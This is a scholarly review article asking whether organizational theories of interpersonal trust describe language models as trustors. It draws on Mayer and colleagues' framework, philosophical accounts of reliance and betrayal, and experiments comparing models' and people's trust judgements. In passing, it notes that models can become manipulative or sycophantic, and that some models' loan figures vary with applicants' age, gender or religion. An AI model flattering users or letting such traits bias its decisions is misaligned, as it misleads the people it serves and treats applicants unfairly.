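# Whether Organizational Theories of Interpersonal Trust Describe Language Models That Trust

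## The theories of trust and what a machine trustor is

A bank gives a language model a small-business owner's loan application and a paragraph on the applicant's history, then asks how much to lend. The bank does not ask whether the model trusts the applicant, but answers of $50,000 and $5,000 would imply different degrees of trust. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) uses a similar case to introduce implicit or emulated trust, which an observer infers from the model's output.

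Most research on trust and AI is about when people trust machines, but in the bank's case the machine is the trustor, the party that trusts, and the applicant is the trustee, the party that the trustor relies on. Organizational psychologists have studied this relation between people for decades, and since about 2022 researchers have borrowed their theories to explain what language models do when deciding how far to rely on someone. Whether this works depends on what the theories claim and what sort of thing a language model is.

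### The ability, benevolence and integrity framework

The central theory comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do something specific that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on this whether or not it can monitor or control the other party. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose.

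Several things look like trust but fall outside this definition. Two employees may cooperate only because a powerful manager would punish either of them for cheating. Neither runs much risk, so neither needs to trust the other. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but his employees won't risk bringing him any. A farmer who plants a crop gambles on rain without trusting anyone, because the weather is not a party to any relationship. And if collateral covers the bank's whole loan, a large loan is weak evidence of trust.

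Mayer and colleagues name three perceived qualities that lead a trustor to trust a trustee: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a company may trust a gifted analyst with technical work but not with the first call to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wishes it well, apart from any profit in doing so. The standard example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being required to or rewarded for it. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs keeps to a principle, but few trustors would find it acceptable enough to credit them with integrity. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives a similar list, in which a speaker's standing rests on intelligence, character and goodwill.

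The three qualities can vary separately. A highly able mentor with a spotless reputation may have no attachment to the protégé, who will then hesitate to admit a mistake. A kind mentor who does not understand the company may do serious damage by telling the wrong person about the mistake. So a lack of any one quality can undermine trust, although the theory leaves open how low each can be before this happens. An able manager might treat others badly but repeatedly look after one employee at the others' expense. That employee has good evidence of the manager's benevolence, but also good reason to wonder how long it will last.

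Whether that employee trusts the manager depends partly on the employee's propensity to trust, which is a general readiness to trust before knowing anything about the trustee. Mayer and colleagues treat propensity as a stable trait that differs with personality, upbringing and culture. It matters most at the start of a relationship. They propose that integrity then matters a lot while the relationship is still new, because a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two parties deal with each other directly.

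A person can be willing to be vulnerable without ever taking a risk. In the theory, the risky act is a further step called risk taking in relationship, for example when a supervisor hands an important account to a subordinate or a lender pays out a loan. The trustor compares its level of trust with the level of perceived risk, and acts only if trust is higher. Perceived risk covers the possible gains and losses, leaving aside anything to do with the particular trustee. For a loan, that would include the sum, the collateral and the state of the local economy. A lender with the same trust in the same applicant can therefore approve a loan of $5,000 and refuse one of $500,000.

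The outcome then changes the lender's opinion of the borrower, for the better if the borrower repays and for the worse if the borrower defaults. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the outcome changes the three perceived qualities, which in turn change trust, so the lender's next decision depends on which quality it has reassessed. A lender who attributes a missed payment to poor bookkeeping lowers its estimate of the borrower's ability, and might lend again if the borrower hires an accountant. Discovering hidden debts lowers the lender's estimate of integrity instead, which hiring an accountant would not repair. Circumstances can also keep an outcome from changing these estimates. Employees who learn that a manager reversed a decision on orders from above stop holding the reversal against the manager's integrity. Likewise, good conduct under strict controls may show only that the controls work.

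Causes, trust and results are thus distinct, and a proper test of the theory has to measure each separately. Mayer and colleagues want to measure the willingness to take a risk with a survey and the act of taking it by observing behaviour, and they count monitoring the trustee as the opposite of taking a risk. This gives two kinds of evidence about any trustor. Stated trust is what the trustor reports when asked, and behavioural trust is what an observer infers from a choice that could lead to a loss. The bank model's figure doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because it is more than an opinion about the applicant, but the money at stake belongs to the bank, not the model.

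The theory also covers only trust in one direction, from a specific trustor to a specific trustee, within an organization. Its originators warn that it may not generalize to relationships elsewhere.

### How well the framework predicts people

We can judge how well a model fits the framework only by comparison, and the obvious comparison is with people. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, pooled 132 independent samples of adults in working settings. They first calculated each cause's correlation with trust, corrected for unreliable measurement. They then estimated a weight for each cause: how many standard deviations trust changes when that cause changes by one standard deviation and the other three stay constant.

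| Cause of trust | Correlation with trust | Weight, others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Perceived benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Perceived integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.27 | 0.12 |

All four weights are statistically significant, so each cause contributes something of its own. Multiplying each correlation by its weight and adding the products gives about 0.55, so the four causes together account for a little over half of the variance in trust. That is a lot for a theory in psychology, but some of it probably reflects the method, since the same person often rates both perceived qualities and trust on the same questionnaire.

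Risk taking is harder to predict than trust. Trust correlates with risk taking at 0.42, which corresponds to about 18 per cent of the variance. The correlation may also depend on how researchers measure trust. It was 0.39 for scales that measure willingness to be vulnerable and 0.20 for questions that simply ask people how much they trust someone. However, these figures rest on two and three samples, and Colquitt and colleagues find little effect of the type of measure overall.

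Trust as psychologists measure it accounts for only part of the effect of the three perceived qualities on risk taking. In an equation predicting risk taking, where trust has a weight of 0.25, ability still has a weight of 0.12 and integrity one of 0.15. If the qualities affected behaviour only by producing trust, they would add nothing to the prediction once the level of trust was known.

The three qualities also overlap heavily in people's judgements, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.68. One likely reason is a halo effect, in which people who see someone as good in one respect tend to rate them as good in others. Colquitt and colleagues warn that this much overlap can make the separate weights unstable, especially in small studies. The weights may vary with the relationship too. Integrity correlated at 0.67 with trust in leaders and at 0.13 with trust in coworkers, though the lower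 figure comes from only four samples. So there is no single set of human weights for a language model to match. A model that puts integrity ahead of ability when judging a senior manager would not be unlike people for that reason alone.

### Four rival accounts

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, divides trust itself into two forms. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs that a colleague is reliable and dependable, and it should grow with a good track record, social similarity and professional credentials. Affect-based trust rests on mutual care and concern, and it should grow when colleagues meet often and help each other beyond what their jobs require. People with high cognition-based trust should check up on a colleague less, while people with high affect-based trust should watch for ways to help. McAllister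 tested the theory on 194 managers and professionals, and it became the most prominent multidimensional account of trust. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, doubt that the two forms are distinct. They cite an earlier meta-analysis in which the two correlated at 0.76, and note that "affect-based" trust, as the literature defines it, consists largely of beliefs about the relationship and contains little emotion or mood. They would keep trust as one thing with many possible bases, which is close to the 1995 framework.

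If trust grows with experience, strangers should trust each other very little, yet they often show a good deal of trust at first meeting. McKnight and colleagues' 1998 theory explains this by what people bring with them. Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, list its ingredients as a general disposition to trust, confidence in the surrounding rules and institutions, and beliefs about the other's competence, benevolence and integrity. The 1995 framework mostly leaves confidence in institutions to context. Such confidence matters when, for example, a lender deals calmly with a stranger because courts enforce contracts. The theory suits the bank's model rather well, since the applicant is usually a stranger to it.

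Stephen Marsh worked out a theory in the early 1990s that a computer could run. His later chapter *And so, to Calculations* distinguishes basic trust (the trustor's overall disposition), general trust (in a particular other) and situational trust (in that other, for a particular purpose). The trustor computes two numbers and cooperates if the first exceeds the second:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

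cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

Suppose utility is 0.8, importance 0.5 and general trust 0.9, which makes situational trust 0.36. If risk is 0.3 and competence 0.6, the threshold is 0.25, so the trustor goes ahead. Importance multiplies both situational trust and the threshold, so it does not affect the decision, only how far trust rises or falls afterwards. Competence lowers the threshold in Marsh's theory, whereas ability raises trust itself in the 1995 framework. Marsh's trust values run from −1 to just under +1 and depend partly on what the trustor stands to gain, so Debnath and colleagues are imprecise in describing trust in this theory as a probability.

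Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory requires the most of the trustor. As Debnath and colleagues summarize it, trust is a mental state consisting of beliefs that the trustee is competent, willing and predictable. The trustor forms it by weighing goals, plans and the social setting, and it changes with new information. A lender who trusts a borrower, for example, has the goal of getting the money back with interest, believes that the borrower can and will repay it, and relies on the borrower for that reason. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a trustor meets this description, because two lenders might approve the same loan with different beliefs about the borrower, or one of them might have no such beliefs.

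### The language model as a trustor

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. This process produces the bank's loan figure a few digits at a time.

The context window is the text that a model can process at once. In the bank's case it holds the bank's instructions, the application and anything the loan officer has typed. Unless the bank connects the model to other records, the model's only information about the applicant is that text, apart from general patterns learned in training. This limits the feedback loop from outcomes to later perceptions. While a human lender remembers who defaulted, the model can use last year's default only if a person or memory software puts the record back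 into the text.

Software usually chooses each token by sampling, or drawing at random according to the computed probabilities. The same application may result in $20,000 on one run and $25,000 on the next, so researchers run each prompt many times and average the results. A hundred runs of one model are more like a hundred answers from one lender than one answer from each of a hundred lenders, which matters when comparing their spread with the spread among people.

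A company that deploys a model normally places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of everything else. The bank might use it to demand caution or to assign a persona, a character for the model to write as, such as a credit officer with thirty years in the business. This makes the model's propensity to trust hard to determine. The 1995 framework treats propensity as a stable trait, but a single sentence in a system prompt may shift the figure that a model gives for a complete stranger.

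Training also shapes a model's answers. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text of every kind. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, largely by reinforcing the kinds of answer its developers want. Debnath and colleagues note that people often describe the result as a steady persona that is helpful, harmless and honest, but that models can slip out of it and become manipulative or sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Sycophancy complicates the study of trust because, if the applicant is the one typing, a generous figure may come from a habit of pleasing whoever is in the conversation rather than from an estimate of the applicant's character.

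A model is a much better subject than a person in one respect, because researchers can record and change its internal computation. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. GPT-J-6B, the older, openly available model that Debnath and colleagues examine, produces 4,096 of these numbers for each token at each of its 28 layers. Researchers can change the numbers partway through the computation and see whether the answer changes, which psychologists cannot do with a person. This requires access to the network, and the companies behind the best-known commercial models generally give outsiders only the text their models produce.

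### Three standards for "describes"

The claim that the 1995 framework describes the bank's model could mean three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

It could mean that the framework has predictive fit, which is to say that it predicts the model's outputs, whatever produces them. To test this, a researcher rewrites the application so that the applicant seems more or less able, benevolent or honest, and checks whether the loan amount changes as the theory predicts. This may be enough for a bank that only wants to forecast its model's decisions on ordinary applications. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because the crude rule that nicer descriptions get more money makes many of the same predictions. Fit therefore supports the framework mainly where its predictions differ from that rule's, for instance if praise for an applicant's carpentry does not affect a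 loan to open a bakery. Lerman and Dover, who found that the three qualities predicted models' decisions more closely than people's, caution that similar outputs need not come from similar knowledge or reasoning.

A stronger reading also requires construct validity, the degree to which an instrument measures the quality it is named after. When a person answers Mayer and Davis's widely used questionnaire on trust and its causes by saying they would hand over a critical task unsupervised, psychologists assume the person is really willing to do so. The same answer from a model might reflect that willingness, sycophancy, or possible familiarity with the questionnaire from training. Experiments with money face the same difficulty, because a player who hands money to a partner may be generous rather than trusting. If the instruments measure different qualities in models and people, matching patterns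 of scores are not evidence that the two trust alike, and the human figures in the table above are not a valid benchmark.

The most demanding reading is causal. In the 1995 framework, perceptions produce trust, and trust, set against risk, produces the act. For this to be literally true of the bank's model, its activations would have to contain something that tracks the applicant's apparent integrity, and changing it would have to change the loan. Finding it would not be enough, since a network can carry information that plays no part in its answer. The framework also places trust between the perceptions and the act, so a researcher would look for an intermediate state through which the separate perceptions affect the loan. That state need not carry the whole effect, since measured trust carries only part of it in people. The evidence required also differs between theories. Marsh's theory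 requires quantities that combine roughly as the two formulas say. Castelfranchi and Falcone's requires states that function as beliefs about the applicant and as a goal that the applicant could frustrate, and it is much less clear what a researcher should look for there.

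## Whether a language model can meet the definition of a trustor

A parent who leaves a child with a babysitter meets every part of Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition of trust. The parent chooses to go out, expects the sitter to look after the child, and has a great deal to lose if the sitter doesn't. Mayer and colleagues had people in mind, but they call the trustor only "a party", which leaves room for a language model. To count as a trustor, the model would have to be willing to be vulnerable and expect another party to do something important to the model.

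### The definition, clause by clause

A trustor must have an alternative to count as willing. Mayer and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust. Someone who leaves the house unarmed every morning without thinking about it shows only confidence. A person trusts when they see that others might disappoint them and go ahead anyway. A model would therefore need another option, such as checking a partner's work or refusing to proceed, and its choice would have to depend on the risk.

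Some of what researchers call trust between AI agents (models that act through software) may fail this test. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) applies the term wherever one agent relies on another's output. It cites ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents write software in stages and pass each stage's output to the next with little checking of its meaning. If the receiving agent cannot check or reject what it receives, the engineer who built the system accepted the risk, rather than the agent.

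To be vulnerable, a model would need something that the trustee's conduct could damage or take away. This would have to be a resource, such as a budget, or at least an unfinished task, that is in some sense the model's own.

The expectation clause is probably the easiest to meet. The model would need an internal state that represents what this trustee is likely to do, changes with evidence about the trustee, and affects the model's choices. A written prediction that the sitter will be reliable is weak evidence of such a state, because the prediction may not affect any decision. Mayer and colleagues also require the trustor to perceive the other party as acting with volition, so the model would have to treat a sitter who chose to leave early differently from one who left because of a fire alarm.

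The part of the definition that is hardest to apply to a language model is that the outcome must be important to the trustor. An outcome could be important to a model in the weak sense that one of its goals depends on it, or in the stronger sense that the model itself is better or worse off. Mayer and colleagues cite Kee and Knox (1970), who held that a study of trust needs meaningful incentives and a trustor who is aware of the risk. Telling a model that it stands to lose $100 may make it aware of the risk, but this creates an incentive only if losing $100 matters to the model in one of these two senses.

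### The argument that a model has nothing to lose

A sceptic can turn the last clause into a general argument:

1. To trust someone is to be willing to be vulnerable to them.
2. A party can be vulnerable only if it could lose something important to it.
3. Nothing is, or could be, important to a language model.
4. So a language model cannot be vulnerable, and has nothing to be willing to risk.
5. Therefore a language model cannot trust.

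Premises 1 and 2 come almost directly from Mayer and colleagues. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) supports a stronger version of premise 2, in which genuine trust means being vulnerable "as a person oneself", because a breach of trust harms the relationship as well as whatever the trustor was counting on.

Premise 3 needs the words "or could be" because trust is only a willingness to take a risk, and someone with no money may still be willing to lend to a friend. So a model's lack of a bank account does not disqualify it as a trustor. The sceptic has to show that losing money would not matter to the model even if it had some. The closest human case to such a model is the Stoic whom Annette Baier mentions in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), who has nothing to entrust to anyone because he is attached only to things that nobody else can harm.

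It doesn't matter much who owns the thing at stake. Baier counts people's children and their well-being among the things they entrust to others, and a parent is vulnerable to harm done to a child. A human loan officer lends the bank's money and can still trust the borrower, partly because the officer's job may be at risk, and perhaps also because the officer cares whether the bank gets its money back. The model's lack of property therefore hardly affects the argument, which depends on whether anything matters to the model.

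A trustor also does not have to calculate its losses. In *Trust Versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer conclude from work on economic games that people trust partly because they believe they should, and weigh gain and loss less than a theory of rational self-interest implies. Relying on strangers because of a norm learned in training would therefore not make a model different from people. The finding does not undermine premise 2, because people who trust for this reason still make themselves vulnerable.

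The argument depends mainly on premise 3. If things can matter only to a being with feelings or welfare, the premise may well be true, and no record of a model's choices would refute it. If having a goal is enough for things to matter to a model, the premise may be false of models that already exist.

### Trust and mere reliance

A sceptic who denies that a model can trust can still say, as philosophers would, that it relies on a partner when it uses the partner's work unchecked. Baier defines trust as reliance on another's good will. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Customers who learn that someone has poisoned food in a local shop may keep buying there because they count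 on security guards to frighten off poisoners.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Richard Holton holds that relying on something to happen means planning on the assumption that it will, even with some doubts. An agent that builds on a partner's code without testing it seems to do this. Holton thinks trust also requires a participant stance, which includes being ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails.

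Russell Hardin instead requires a belief about motive. In a passage that *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes, the trustor believes that the other party takes the trustor's interests into account "because they are mine". A model's belief of this kind could be true only if the model had interests, which brings back premise 3. Hardin also thinks that trustworthy people take the trustor's interests into account because they want the relationship to continue. A babysitter would have little reason to want this with a model that will have no record of her the next day.

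Most writing on betrayal and machines treats the machine as the trustee. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) argues that a robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them, since betrayal involves self-interest and an intention to harm. When the machine is the trustor, a human trustee can easily have both, as when a seller lies for profit to a language model acting as a purchasing agent. It is unclear whether the seller has betrayed the model or only misinformed it. A complaint of betrayal in the model's output would not settle this, because models are trained on many such complaints written by people.

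Betrayal is an unreliable test of trust, even among people. Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that most of the later literature ignores the second possibility. Cogley objects that philosophers used feelings of betrayal to detect trust without having examined betrayal itself. Parents may lend a teenager the car while half expecting misuse, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. If the teenager misuses it, the parents will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed. Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, describes the opposite case, in which someone does what the trustor wanted, but only under coercion, and so betrays the trust without disappointing it. If that is right, an experiment that records only whether a partner did what the trustor wanted cannot distinguish trust from reliance.

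*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* draws a more usable distinction, which is that practical reasons can lead someone to rely on another person but not to trust them. A parent might rely on a stranger for an hour in exchange for $1,000, but the money would not make the parent trust the stranger. A system prompt that orders an agent to accept its partner's work gives the agent the same kind of reason to rely on the partner. A researcher could test for trust by varying the reward for relying on the partner while keeping the evidence about the partner constant, then checking whether the agent's estimate of the partner stays the same when its choice changes.

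The 1995 definition is less strict than Baier's. It excludes trust in clocks and weather, which have no volition, but treats good will as only one of three perceived qualities that lead to trust. So a model that could never be betrayed might still meet the definition organizational psychologists use.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a goal because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) give the fullest theory of trust along these lines in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. They agree with the sceptic that an agent without goals could not care about anything and so could not trust. But they want to model artificial agents as well as people, and they require a trustor to have a structure of goals and beliefs rather than a human body or feelings.

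In the babysitter example, the parent's goal is to keep the child safe. The parent believes that the sitter is able and willing to look after the child, that she knows she is able to, and that she will not change her mind. The parent also believes that using a sitter is necessary, or at least better than the alternatives, and that the child will be safe as a result. Trust is the mental side of delegating the task to the sitter.

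This theory also directly answers premise 3. An agent with a goal always has something to lose when it delegates, because any failed delegation leaves the goal unachieved and wastes the resources and opportunities used in delegating. Castelfranchi and Falcone reject the older view that trust arises only when the possible loss exceeds the possible gain.

Programmers have already built trustors of this kind. *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, by Hübner, Lorini and colleagues, implements the theory in a program organized around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (a BDI agent). Jorge, Tielman and Jonker use the term "artificial trust" for an agent's beliefs about a human teammate's competence and willingness. A sceptic will reply that labelling a piece of data "goal" does not make anything matter to a program, and this seems right for very simple programs. The functionalist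 then has to say how rich a role a state must play to count as a goal, which the list of beliefs does not specify.

Language models raise a different difficulty, because nobody has labelled their internal states. It is still disputed whether the models have beliefs at all, a question Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon addressed at the conference PhAI (2025). Functionalists can therefore say only that a model can trust if it contains states that play this role.

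It does yield a fairly sharp prediction. Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of separate beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × likelihood of actually doing it

Suppose two sitters both have every opportunity to do the job, which sets the first term at 1. One scores 0.9 for ability and 0.5 for turning up and doing the work, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.9, so the overall probability is 0.45 for both. A trustor with only that probability would treat them alike, but one with the full set of beliefs would offer the first sitter a bonus and the second some training. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede to the economist Oliver Williamson that if trust were only a subjective probability, the word would be redundant. On their theory, then, a language model that responded only to the overall probability would be betting on the sitter rather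 than trusting her.

### The operational reply

Other researchers define trust by what an agent does when it could lose something by its choice. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a game in which agents pay to check a teammate's work and may be eliminated if they act on a wrong answer. Chen treats reduced checking of a reliable teammate as trust and makes no claim about internal beliefs or about trust in its "fuller human sense". A behavioural measure of trust should use a choice that depends on the partner's history, is specific to that partner, and has a downside for the agent. It should also rule out cases where the agent skips a check simply because it already knows the answer.

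*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) likewise treats dependence on others as a gamble for any autonomous agent, and mistrust as the rate at which the agent checks on them. It adds that machines can check each other at an almost limitless rate. Experimenters therefore have good reason to charge agents for checking, since otherwise an agent has little reason to stop. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, define trust as voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about another agent, where the resource at risk may be money, time or computing power. Their definition is less neutral than Chen's because it includes the disputed words "voluntary" and "beliefs".

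The operational reply avoids the nothing-to-lose argument by giving trust a weaker meaning. An email filter that stops scanning attachments from senders with a clean record appears to meet all four of Chen's conditions. Its behaviour depends on each sender's history and is specific to that sender, scanning uses computing time, skipping a scan risks a virus, and the contents of an unopened attachment are unknown. Yet few people would call the filter willing to be vulnerable. The measure may still be very useful for predicting how a team of agents will behave.

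A trustor can also check less without trusting more if the stakes are lower, so a drop in checking is evidence of trust only if the stakes have not changed. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that Mayer and colleagues separate trust from monitoring. Philosophers often hold instead that monitoring rules out trust, because nobody can betray a person who is monitoring them.

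### An adviser and an agent

Suppose a user asks a model whether to leave a four-year-old with a nineteen-year-old sitter who has a first-aid certificate and two good references, and the model recommends hiring her. Now suppose an agent has 100 credits to deliver a piece of software. It buys a component from another developer for 40 credits and can pay 10 more to test it. If the agent skips the test and the component is faulty, the agent loses the 40 credits and fails the task.

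| Clause | Model advising on a babysitter | Agent with its own budget |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | No: the user decides whether to take the risk | Yes, if its choice to skip the test depends on the risk |
| Vulnerability | No: the child and parents bear the harm | Yes, in the sense that it can lose credits and fail |
| Expectation | Possibly: it predicts what the sitter will do | Yes, if its choice follows the developer's record |
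| Importance | Only if the child's safety works as a goal of the model | Yes, if finishing the task works as a goal; unknown if welfare is required |

A friend who recommends the same sitter also leaves most of the risk to the parents. But the friend can lose the parents' good opinion, may care about the child, and might say, "I'd leave my own children with her." A model can produce that sentence but has no children. Post-training might make the child's safety function as one of the model's goals, which would make the model more like the friend. But the user would still be the one who hands over the child, so in Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the model evaluates the sitter without delegating anything to her.

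The agent comes closer to meeting the definition than the adviser does because it has a budget, but that budget may be only a number in a prompt. If the agent is as likely to skip the test when the component costs 90 credits as when it costs 1, the credits don't function as something it can lose. The same doubt would apply to real money, which would also have to affect the agent's choices. If the definition requires a trustor to have welfare, the agent comes no closer to meeting it than the adviser does.

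### What is left to experiment

Settling the adviser's case does not require an experiment. The bank's model in the loan example is also an adviser if it only suggests a figure to a loan officer. Studies of such models can show whether perceived ability, benevolence and integrity shape a model's judgement of a person, but that judgement is at most a cause of trust. Lerman and Dover rightly call what they infer from such outputs "emulated" trust.

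Argument alone cannot decide whether agents with something at stake are trustors. Behavioural experiments cannot settle the dispute over welfare either, because an agent with goals but no welfare could make the same choices as one with both. But researchers can test whether an agent's choices change with the size of the loss and the partner's record, and whether it responds differently to a partner who can't do the job and one who won't. They can also look inside the network for states that function as expectations and goals. An agent that failed all of these tests would not be a trustor even by the functionalist's standard.

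## Experiments that vary a person's ability, benevolence and integrity

A language model that advises parents on a babysitter may not be a trustor, but its judgement of the sitter could still follow the 1995 framework. Lerman and Dover tested this by describing invented people to language models and to about 1,000 human participants. They reported in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2026 that the models' judgements often fit the framework better than the participants' did.

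### The design

The experiment has five scenarios. Four involve deciding how much to lend a small-business owner, how much to donate to the founder of a nonprofit, how to rate a senior manager, or whether to trust a babysitter. The fifth concerns a trip. Each description makes the person's ability high or low, and does the same for benevolence and integrity, which gives eight combinations. With 18 combinations of age, gender and religion, this makes 144 descriptions per scenario. Lerman and Dover gave each description 12 times to each of five models, including GPT-5 and versions of Google's Gemini, for 43,200 runs. About 200 people took part in each scenario.

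A loan prompt with this design might describe a 45-year-old Christian woman who runs a small bakery. She is very good at her trade and goes out of her way to help the people she deals with, but she often breaks her word. A second prompt would be identical except that she keeps every promise.

Each run is a single conversation. The model first reads the scenario and the description, then gives a number that measures its trust, such as the amount it would lend. Finally, it rates the person's ability, benevolence and integrity.

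Able people in this experiment are dishonest as often as they are honest, so the effects of ability and honesty are much easier to separate than in surveys of employees. Because only the description changes, a higher average loan to bakers described as honest shows that the words about honesty raised it. A correlation in a survey can't show this, since employees may come to see a manager as honest because they already trust her.

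### Stronger reactions, and often a closer fit

Models rated a person with a high level of a quality above a person with a low level by 3.58, 3.29 and 3.22 points for the three qualities. People also rated the person with the high level higher, but by less than half as much (1.57, 1.49 and 1.28 points).

Lerman and Dover then used the three ratings to predict the trust figure. In most combinations of model and scenario the ratings predicted it well, though in some they predicted it poorly. The fit was better for newer models and for scenarios that are common in research on trust. In the trip scenario, the regression explained 36.6 per cent of the variance in GPT-5's answers and 24.4 per cent of the variance in people's. (These figures are adjusted R², which allows for the number of predictors.) People's results varied enormously between scenarios:

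| Scenario | Variance explained in people's answers |
|---|---|
| Senior manager | 61.5% |
| Trip | 24.4% |
| Babysitter | 21.4% |
| Loan | 4.0% |
| Donation | 0.4% |

The manager figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78 between predicted and actual answers, and the loan figure to one of about 0.20. So how well people fitted the theory depended on the scenario. When they rated a manager, they fitted it about as well as the employees in Colquitt and colleagues' meta-analysis, where four causes explained a little over half of the variance in trust. They fitted it worst in the two scenarios that asked for a sum of money.

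The theory gives a reason for this, since a loan is a form of risk taking and depends on more than trust. Two people with the same opinion of the baker may offer her $2,000 and $40,000 because they have different ideas of what a small business needs or how much a lender can afford to lose. Donations are even further from the theory, since a donor may care about the cause and hardly think about the founder. Someone rating a manager has less else to consider, and probably uses a scale much like the one for the manager's qualities. Comparisons between models and people therefore make sense only within one scenario. Comparing GPT-5's 36.6 per cent for the trip with people's 0.4 per cent for the donation tells us very little about either.

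Benevolence mattered least of the three qualities. According to *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), Hebrew University's account of the study, models resemble people in favouring competence and integrity. In Colquitt and colleagues' figures, by contrast, benevolence has a larger weight than integrity. The weak result is still compatible with the framework, though it hardly tests what the framework claims about benevolence. Mayer and colleagues expect benevolence to matter less at the start of a relationship, and every person in these scenarios is a stranger to the model. The baker's kindness to her customers is also little evidence of whether she wishes the lender well, which is what benevolence means in the theory.

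Models also exaggerate effects in experiments on topics other than trust. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two large comparisons, one of 156 experiments in psychology and management and one of 70 survey experiments. In both, the effects in models correlated with those in people but were larger. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reviews replications by Cui and colleagues that found the same pattern, and in which GPT-4 often produced significant results where the original studies had found none. If a model reacts to the baker's honesty twice as strongly as a person does, this may just be how models usually react to experimental manipulations.

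The closest parallel to Lerman and Dover's experiment concerns liking. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models and 198 people the same profiles of six employees at a startup. Two were socially attractive, two were mixed and two were unattractive. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.98. But on a seven-point scale, the models rated the attractive employees about half a point higher than people did, and the unattractive ones about half a point lower. Models and people differed most clearly over Theo, who has limited warmth and is not always available. People ranked him above a colleague called Priya, but the models ranked him below her.

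### Whether models keep the three qualities apart

Hebrew University reports a second difference between models and people. People blend someone's traits into a general impression, which is known as a halo effect. Models do this much less and score competence, integrity and kindness "almost like separate columns in a spreadsheet".

A halo effect alone would shrink the gaps in people's ratings. Suppose someone's rating of the baker's ability depends half on her ability as described and half on the average of all three qualities. Her described ability then has a total weight of two-thirds (a half, plus a third of the other half), so a rater who would otherwise show a gap of 3.3 points would show one of 2.2. People's gaps averaged about 1.4, so a halo of this strength would explain a good part of the difference but not all. Some people also avoid the ends of a scale or read carelessly, which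 could shrink the gaps further.

But a halo effect does not explain why the theory predicts people's trust less well. If a general impression of the baker shaped both the three ratings and the loan, the ratings would still predict the loan. Each rating's separate contribution would be hard to estimate in a regression, but together the ratings could explain just as much of the variance.

It is also doubtful that models generally rate different traits independently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models on grading student essays by several criteria. It measured halo, the correlation between a grader's scores on different criteria after a statistical model removes the effects of the essay's overall quality and the grader's severity. The models' median halo was 0.19 on one set of English essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human graders. On another set, it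 was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The models therefore showed a halo, but Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that it was larger than people's and regards the comparison as unsettled. The halo fell by about half when models scored each criterion in a separate call. Lerman and Dover collected all three ratings in one conversation, which should have encouraged a halo, so that arrangement does not explain the separation they found.

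A more likely cause is that their descriptions state all three qualities outright, so a rater who reads that the baker is skilled and breaks promises does not have to guess her ability or integrity. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested models that accept images and found a strong halo when information about character was missing. The models had to choose between a good trait and its opposite, such as trustworthy or untrustworthy, for faces in original and beautified photographs. Attractiveness made a significant difference in 92.6 per cent of these choices, nearly always in favour of the beautified face. Lerman and Dover could test this explanation directly by leaving one quality out of their descriptions. If the description omitted the baker's honesty, a model with no halo would give her the same integrity rating whether she was good or bad at baking.

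### Age, gender and religion

Some descriptions in the experiment differ only in the person's age, gender or religion, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from those details. Lerman and Dover found such differences mainly in the scenarios about money. Older people often received more, but sometimes less. Religion also affected the sums, as did gender for some models in some scenarios. Results also differed between models, so an applicant might do worse at one bank than at another that uses a different model.

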